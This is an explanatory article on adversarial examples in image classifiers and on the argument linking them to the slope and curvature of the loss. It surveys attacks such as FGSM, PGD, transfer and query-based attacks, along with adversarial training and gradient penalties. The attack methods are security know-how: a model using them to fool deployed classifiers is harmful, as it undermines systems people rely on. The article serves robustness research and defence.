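# Adversarial robustness and the geometry of the loss landscape: the argument and its critics

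## What adversarial examples are and what the landscape argument says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network had labeled correctly. A person can hardly see the pattern, but the network now gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect since 2013, mostly in image classifiers. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy under such changes.

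Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One influential explanation, the landscape argument, attributes them to the steepness and curvature of the loss. A network's error, taken as a function of the input, forms a surface over the space of all possible images. According to this argument, the surface is steep or sharply bent near ordinary images, so a small step in the right direction raises the error a great deal. Attackers find that direction by following the slope. On this account, flattening the loss makes a model robust.

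### Classifiers, losses and budgets

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, written as a list of numbers, and returns a label. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The last layer produces one score per label, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable label. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe how this divides the input space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

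The loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the prediction fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many labelled images, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts a single image $x$ to raise the loss on that image.

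The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation the rules allow. Its size depends on the norm, the measure of length. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, so an attacker working within an $\ell_2$ limit can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately and lets all of them change at once.

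Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value ranges from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The customary $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so an attacker may change each value by at most 8 on the original scale. An attacker who changes every value by the full amount moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, more than three times the customary $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

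A much smaller change can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by changing each colour value by 0.007 in the internal units of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon.

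Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack is part of the definition because the figure is too high if the attack misses adversarial examples within the budget.

### The discovery and the linearity hypothesis

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation method, to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in networks for both handwritten digits and photographs. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversarial change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation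 of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

Adversarial examples puzzled their discoverers, because the networks that misclassified them did well on new images. The discoverers guessed that adversarial examples occupy pockets of extremely low probability, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain one, even though every test image would have one nearby. Others attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

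Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, that the networks are too linear. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the sum by $w^\top\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest shift comes from $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which pushes every input in the direction that raises the sum. If $m$ is the average absolute weight, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the shift is about $96m$. Perturbations of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so for weights of equal size the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or less than $2m$. This explains why random noise is harmless but a tiny perturbation aligned with the weights does damage.

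Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that deep networks, though not linear, have nearly linear components, which designers choose because they are easy to train. They also traced a network's scores along a single adversarial direction and found wrong answers over a long unbroken stretch, not at the scattered points that the pocket theory would predict. Their idea has since become known as the linearity hypothesis, a name recorded in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

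### Attacks

The hypothesis led directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the image, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Backpropagation, the routine that also computes gradients for training, delivers it in one pass. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every number by the full budget:

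$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier, FGSM makes the worst possible change to the input within the budget $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made from MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

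A single gradient step is less effective when the loss surface curves. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites FGSM error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for perturbations of 2 to 32 colour levels. Making the perturbation sixteen times larger helped the attacker very little, which suggests that the slope at the starting point is a poor guide over longer distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides more direct evidence. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and if the linearity hypothesis held strictly, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces and that the path between them was more non-linear than a path in a random direction, which rules out the strict version of the hypothesis. A linear attack can still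 succeed, however, because a function can cross many creases and keep rising overall.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with bends by taking many short steps and computing the gradient afresh at each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal S=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

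The search starts from a random $\delta^0$ inside the budget. Each step moves every number by $\alpha$, and the projection then resets any number beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ to the limit. Training typically uses ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross the allowed region and change direction along the way. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who made the method standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), restarted it from many random points and often reached solutions of comparable quality. The results would have varied more if the loss surface had been full of poor local maxima.

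FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need the target model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack doesn't need them, because it builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this works even between models that share no training data. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Examples made with the smallest distortion that fooled one network raised the other's error rate only to 5.9%. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate reached 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

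Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that different networks learn similar functions from the same task. In their test, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases.

Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. They try a change to the input, check the new scores and keep whatever helps. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists six such attacks against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with success rates of 99 to 100% and averages of 60 to 841 queries per image. It gives no average distortion for most of the attacks, so their ranking means little, but keeping the weights secret is clearly poor protection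 on its own.

Because any single attack can fail for reasons peculiar to one model, researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of APGD (a form of PGD that sets its own step sizes), a targeted version of an attack called FAB, and Square. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes FAB as minimising the size of the perturbation and Square as a gradient-free attack that needs few queries.

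Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% for one network under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The difference is much smaller for strong adversarially trained models, about one percentage point according to Bartoldson and colleagues. No fixed suite of attacks can cover every defence, so for an unusual one researchers design an adaptive attack based on how that defence works.

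### Adversarial training and the current record

The most successful defence turns the attack into part of the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* states it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst perturbation of each image, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of those worst losses low over the data distribution $\mathcal D$. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem at every training step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

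Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation. They trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But one-step training can fail completely. At a perturbation budget of 12/255, the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 80.23% accuracy on clean images but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

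The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the progress of such methods. In its main ranking, for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues reaches 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry, a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. An attacker can therefore turn its answer from right to wrong on about one in five test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June 2026.

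Defended models are also less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 defended models from this ranking with ordinary classifiers, the best of which scores 99.50% on clean images. The defended models averaged 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. Part of the 12-point gap in clean accuracy comes from older or smaller architectures, and it shrinks to 7.6 points when the defended models are compared with ordinary networks of matching design.

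Some results outside the leaderboard are higher, though they don't change the general picture. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a gap of nearly 21 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a model that makes random choices as it runs, but this was measured with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, so the figure is not directly comparable.

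The gap between current robust accuracy and 100% overstates how much improvement is possible. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network, because some of those images no longer looked like their original class. A perturbation of 8 levels per colour value is usually slight, but it can occasionally change what such a small picture shows.

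### Two landscapes

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, and the literature uses "loss landscape" for two different surfaces. The input landscape, which an attacker moves across, is the loss as a function of $x$ with the weights fixed. The weight landscape, which training moves across, is the loss as a function of $\theta$ with the data fixed. For CIFAR-10, the input landscape has 3,072 dimensions, while the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their extrapolation have 6 million to 316 million weights.

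Each surface has its own gradient and its own Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes from point to point. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the Hessian over the weights, $\nabla^2_\theta L$, when it reviews work linking flat minima to better performance on new data. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the input landscape, showing the loss around a single image along the gradient and along a random direction. The landscape argument is about the input landscape, and flatness in one landscape does not by itself establish flatness in the other.

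### The argument in four premises

Near an image $x$, with input gradient $g$ and input Hessian $H$, the loss after a small perturbation is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The linearity hypothesis concerns the term in $g$. The landscape argument keeps that term, adds the one in $H$, and runs as follows.

1. **Slope and curvature fix how much a small change can raise the loss.** For small enough perturbations of a smooth loss this is calculus. Whether 8/255 is small enough is an empirical matter, and a higher loss becomes a wrong answer only once the input crosses the decision boundary.

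2. **Ordinary training leaves both large in some directions.** The qualification about direction is essential. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that in most random cross-sections the decision boundary lies far from the image, while in a few chosen directions it lies very close.

3. **Reducing them makes the model robust.** *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* states this outright: a flatter landscape around the input implies greater robustness, since a successful attack may then need a stronger perturbation. Much depends on whether the surface is flat throughout the budget or only at the points where someone has measured it.

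4. **Changing a network's internal representations changes slope and curvature, and so both the attacker's signal and the model's robustness.** *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) rescales internal activations and reports a gain of 4.99 points against a set of gradient-based attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) blocks small variations of internal features around their average. Added to the top network on RobustBench, it raised the AutoAttack figure from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that substituted a usable gradient for the blocked one brought the figure down to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the addition.

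Critics argue that a harder search does not imply fewer adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, the examples still exist within the allowed perturbation size, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

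## Input gradients: how steepness limits or permits damage

For a very small perturbation $\delta$, the slope of the loss determines how much damage an attacker can do. The curvature term is negligible, and the loss changes by about $g^\top\delta=\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$, where $g=\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient.

The attacker wants the largest value of this sum that the budget allows. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, gives it exactly:

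$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,\qquad \|g\|_q=\Big(\sum_i|g_i|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

An input change of size $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm raises the loss by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the input gradient, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$.

An $\ell_\infty$ budget pairs with the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates, and the best perturbation is the FGSM step. An $\ell_2$ budget pairs with the $\ell_2$ norm, and the best perturbation points along the gradient. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, which caps the total change over all pixel values, the attacker changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient.

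### A worked example

Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 pixel values and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and suppose that every coordinate of the gradient has size 0.01. A perturbation that matches the sign of every coordinate raises the loss by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3072\approx 0.96 .$$

With random signs, the typical change is only

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.017 .$$

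The aligned perturbation does $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times as much damage, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, so a rise of 0.96 divides that probability by about 2.6. A probability of 0.90 falls to 0.34. A classifier is always right when the correct label has a probability above one half, which means a loss below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. With ten classes, it is always wrong when the loss is above $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. The loss in this example rises to about 1.07, between the two thresholds, so the outcome depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other nine labels.

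### Why larger images have steeper losses

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that the gradient norm in a typical network grows with the size of the image. They traced this growth to the way engineers set the network's starting weights.

A single neuron connected to $d$ pixel values shows the mechanism. Engineers draw its starting weights at random with variance proportional to $1/d$, so that its output varies by about the same amount however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt d$. The weights are the neuron's gradient, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is about $d\times 1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the shift would grow in proportion to $d$, because they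 held the average weight fixed. Smaller weights would prevent this growth, but in a deep network the signal would then fade before it reached the output.

The same growth appears under any $\ell_p$ norm if the budget keeps the change to each pixel value constant as $d$ grows. This requires $\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, because changing each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon_\infty$ produces a perturbation of $\ell_p$ length $\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$.

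For a deep network, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wrote the derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel value as a sum over paths. Each path runs from the pixel value through the layers to the output and contributes the product of the weights along it. A path counts only if every ReLU on it is active. (A ReLU is the common activation function that passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero.) Squaring the sum and averaging over random weights removes all the cross terms. A neuron with $n$ inputs has weights of variance $2/n$, and its ReLU is active half the time, so it contributes a factor of $1/n$. For a pixel value $x_i$ and a score $f_k$, this leaves

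$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{\text{paths from } x_i}\;\prod_{\text{neurons on the path}}\frac1n .$$

Each product on the right is the probability of one random walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing one of the $n$ inputs at random at every neuron. Every walk ends at a pixel value, so the probabilities of all the walks add up to 1. The squared $\ell_2$ norm of the score's gradient therefore averages 1, however deep or wide the network is and however its layers connect. If the $d$ coordinates contribute equally to this total, each has size about $1/\sqrt d$ and the $\ell_1$ norm is about $\sqrt d$. The gradient of the loss is a weighted mixture of the scores' gradients and scales the same way.

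The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The neurons form layers, and every neuron outside the input has a ReLU that blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and variance $2/n$. They are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron.
- For the result about single coordinates, every pixel value must reach the output through the same pattern of connections. This holds exactly in fully connected networks and almost exactly in convolutional ones, apart from the image borders.

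Standard initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights by design, but they stop holding once training begins. The claim that architecture doesn't matter also has limits. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers unchanged. Average pooling, which replaces a block of $n$ neighbouring values with their mean, lowers the gradient because its weights are fixed at $1/n$. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than similar networks without it, though less so than the theory predicted. Their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

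### Random networks and the single gradient step

Theorists have proved that in networks with random weights, a small perturbation is enough to move an input across the decision boundary. These networks have a single output $f(x)$, whose sign is the label.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first such theorem for Euclidean distance. For any fixed input and most draws of the weights, an attacker who follows the gradient in small steps reaches the opposite label after a distance of roughly $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, the root-mean-square of the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image where this is 0.5, the distance equals the customary $\ell_2$ budget and amounts to a change of about two colour levels per pixel value. The theorem leaves constants and logarithmic factors open, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

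A year later, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, reduced the attack to one step. Their explanation uses three magnitudes. If $\|x\|_2=\sqrt d$, then with high probability

$$|f(x)|\lesssim 1,\qquad \|\nabla f(x)\|_2\approx 1,\qquad \|\nabla^2 f(x)\|\lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

up to constants and logarithms, where the last norm is the largest curvature in any direction. A step of length about 1 against the sign of $f$ changes the output by about 1, enough to flip its sign. Over that distance the gradient itself changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the starting direction stays good all the way. A ReLU network has no Hessian at its creases, so for that case Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. They also noted that in their ReLU model one fixed direction works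 for different inputs, which matches the "universal" perturbations that experimenters had found in real networks.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) later extended the one-step result to networks with any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, without requiring near-linearity in every other direction.

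The proof for convolutional networks came later, because these networks reuse the same weights across the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer. In high dimensions, almost every rotation lies close to one that gives the opposite label. This proves that an adversarial example exists nearby but gives no way to find it. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step again finds one when the activation function is smooth. They conjecture that the same holds for ReLU.

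| Theorem | Networks covered | Main condition on width | How to reach the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | Smooth: less than exponential in $d$. ReLU: from about $d\log^2 d$ to about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | One gradient step |
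| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activations | No upper limit | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, ReLU, fixed depth | No upper limit | Existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activations, fixed depth | Little growth from layer to layer | One gradient step |

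These results favour the linearity hypothesis and complicate the landscape argument. Random networks are vulnerable even though their curvature is close to zero, so reducing curvature would not protect them. The lack of curvature even helps a single gradient step succeed. Their slope is large relative to their output, though not in absolute terms. For a linear function $w^\top x$ with random $w$, the output is typically $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the product of the gradient's length and the input's length, so a perturbation much shorter than the input can cancel the output.

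Bartlett and colleagues showed that when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its output hardly changes with the input, which also makes it useless.

An untrained network recognises nothing, so a flipped sign isn't yet a mistake in practice. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour, but some evidence suggests that they remain vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28 so that $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d=1$. For most of 1,000 test cases, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. Montanari and Wu also cite a theorem by Vardi and colleagues about trained two-layer ReLU networks that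 classify all their training data correctly. These networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about $\sqrt d$, which is far fewer than any practical dataset contains.

### Penalising the gradient

If steep gradients let attackers do damage, training can penalise them. The simplest method adds the dual norm of the gradient to the loss:

$$L(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q .$$

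The idea is older than adversarial examples. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a version with the $\ell_2$ norm in 1991, hoping to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation because training has to backpropagate twice, once to obtain the input gradient and again to work out how the weights affect its norm.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this penalty and one-step adversarial training are the same thing to first order. Suppose that training gives equal weight to the clean image and to its worst small perturbation, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with FGSM. The dual-norm result then gives

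$$\tfrac12\big[L(x)+L(x+\delta)\big]\approx\tfrac12\big[L(x)+L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q\big]=L(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_q .$$

Training on FGSM examples therefore amounts to an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty, and training on one-step $\ell_2$ attacks amounts to double backpropagation.

To test the equivalence, they trained many convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or seven-step adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. At matching strengths, gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training produced almost identical gradient norms, accuracies and vulnerabilities. The choice of norm hardly mattered. Penalising the $\ell_1$ norm also lowered the $\ell_2$ norm, because the two were proportional across the networks.

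The same experiment provides the best evidence that the slope causes vulnerability. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the share of images whose label an attack could change against the average gradient norm, networks from different training methods fell on nearly the same rising curve. Switching to another attack moved the curve up or down but did not change its shape. This held even for DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary.

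### Larger images and smaller budgets

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the $\sqrt d$ growth survives training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying neighbouring pixels to fill the space. They trained separate networks at each size, all with the same number of weights. Since $d$ grows 64-fold from the smallest size to the largest, the theory predicts an eightfold rise in the $\ell_1$ gradient norm. The measured norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

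Copying pixels adds no information. A network that first averaged each block of copies back into a single pixel would be exactly as robust on the large images as on the small ones. Ordinary training could have produced such a network but did not, which suggests that the extra vulnerability came from the classifier and its training, at least in this experiment. PGD training came close to this solution. As the training attacks grew stronger, the dependence of vulnerability on image size weakened and finally disappeared, with little loss of accuracy until near the end. On genuine 256-pixel photographs in twelve classes, vulnerability again grew with size, but PGD-trained networks benefited from the real detail and did better with the full images than with shrunken copies.

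These experiments allowed only tiny changes to the images. The comparison of training methods allowed changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3 colour levels. The experiment on image size allowed 0.08%, or 0.2 of a level, which is 39 times smaller than the usual 8/255 and too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image. A first-order approximation is likely to be accurate at such small distances, so the close match between slope and vulnerability doesn't show whether the two would also match at 8/255. Even at the 0.08% budget, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradient around it.

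During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to revert to the steep gradients they had before training. Part of the gap probably has a simpler cause. Networks learn to assign probabilities close to 1 to the correct labels of their training images, which shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss even if the underlying scores are still steep.

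After about 40 passes through the data, test accuracy kept improving, but the loss on test images, their gradient norms and their vulnerability all increased. Stopping early sacrificed some accuracy but made the network considerably more robust.

### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

For years gradient penalties looked like a poor substitute for adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, revived them on ImageNet, using images of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values each). They trained a Swin Transformer, a transformer-based image classifier, on clean images only, with an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty set for a budget of 4/255. They compared it with a model of the same design trained adversarially with three PGD steps, then the leading method for ImageNet. Both models started from a network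 already trained on the task.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack. At the full budget, the penalty recovered 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy. Each batch took 63% as long as in adversarial training because the penalty requires five passes through the network instead of eight. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

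A low gradient can also indicate gradient masking, so the team ran checks beyond the standard AutoAttack test, and none suggested that the attacks had failed. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adversarial examples built on the adversarially trained model were less effective than direct attacks, leaving the tested model with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% under 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

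The method needs a smooth activation function. To lower the gradient norm, training must calculate how the gradient changes, but the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1 and jumps between the two. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by replacing its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy. The GELU version reached 60.34% and 30.00%, and SiLU did slightly better. Under adversarial training, the choice of activation changed robust accuracy by less than two percentage points.

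This probably explains many of the disappointing results, since earlier experiments often used ReLU networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had penalised gradients in ReLU networks without trouble, but their tiny budgets required much weaker penalties. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate.

The same team repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a small residual network. The penalised model had 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training. Both robust figures are far below the leaderboard's best, which came from a much larger network. All this evidence comes from one group, and the main ImageNet result concerns a single transformer design. Another group would need to replicate the findings on other architectures to establish how general they are.

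At these larger budgets, the penalty and one-step adversarial training are no longer equivalent. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the Swin Transformer on FGSM examples from random starting points. After 57 passes through the data, it scored 52% against FGSM but only 9.78% against 100 steps of PGD. Training with the gradient penalty never caused such a collapse.

The pattern of the gradient matters as well as its size. The team had noticed that the gradients of robust models trace the outlines in a picture, while those of ordinary models look like noise. In another experiment, they left the size alone and trained the network so that the gradient of a class score concentrated on the edges of objects in the image. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0% to 35.02%, and accuracy on clean images was 76.80%.

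The remaining gap between the penalty and adversarial training shows where the first-order account fails. The gap grows from 0.42 points at a budget of 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The gaps at the smaller budgets might be wider if the adversarial training had also targeted those budgets. At the clean images, both models have an average $\ell_2$ gradient norm of 0.31. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient grows faster in the penalised model. Its training flattened the loss only at the images themselves, so the slope can be steep again a few colour levels away.

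## Curvature: how far the local slope can be trusted

Curvature determines how far from an image its loss gradient can be trusted. The gradient predicts the loss across the whole perturbation budget when curvature is low, but only over a short step when it is high.

### The input Hessian and the curvature profile

The input Hessian collects the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values:

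$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, and a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in image space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means the slope stays constant. The curvature profile is the list of all eigenvalues in order of size.

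ReLU networks need some care here. Their scores are linear between creases, so the second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the surface bends sharply over a distance of a few colour levels. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore compared gradients a finite distance $h$ apart:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

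This takes two gradients per direction $z$ and picks up every crease that lies between the two points.

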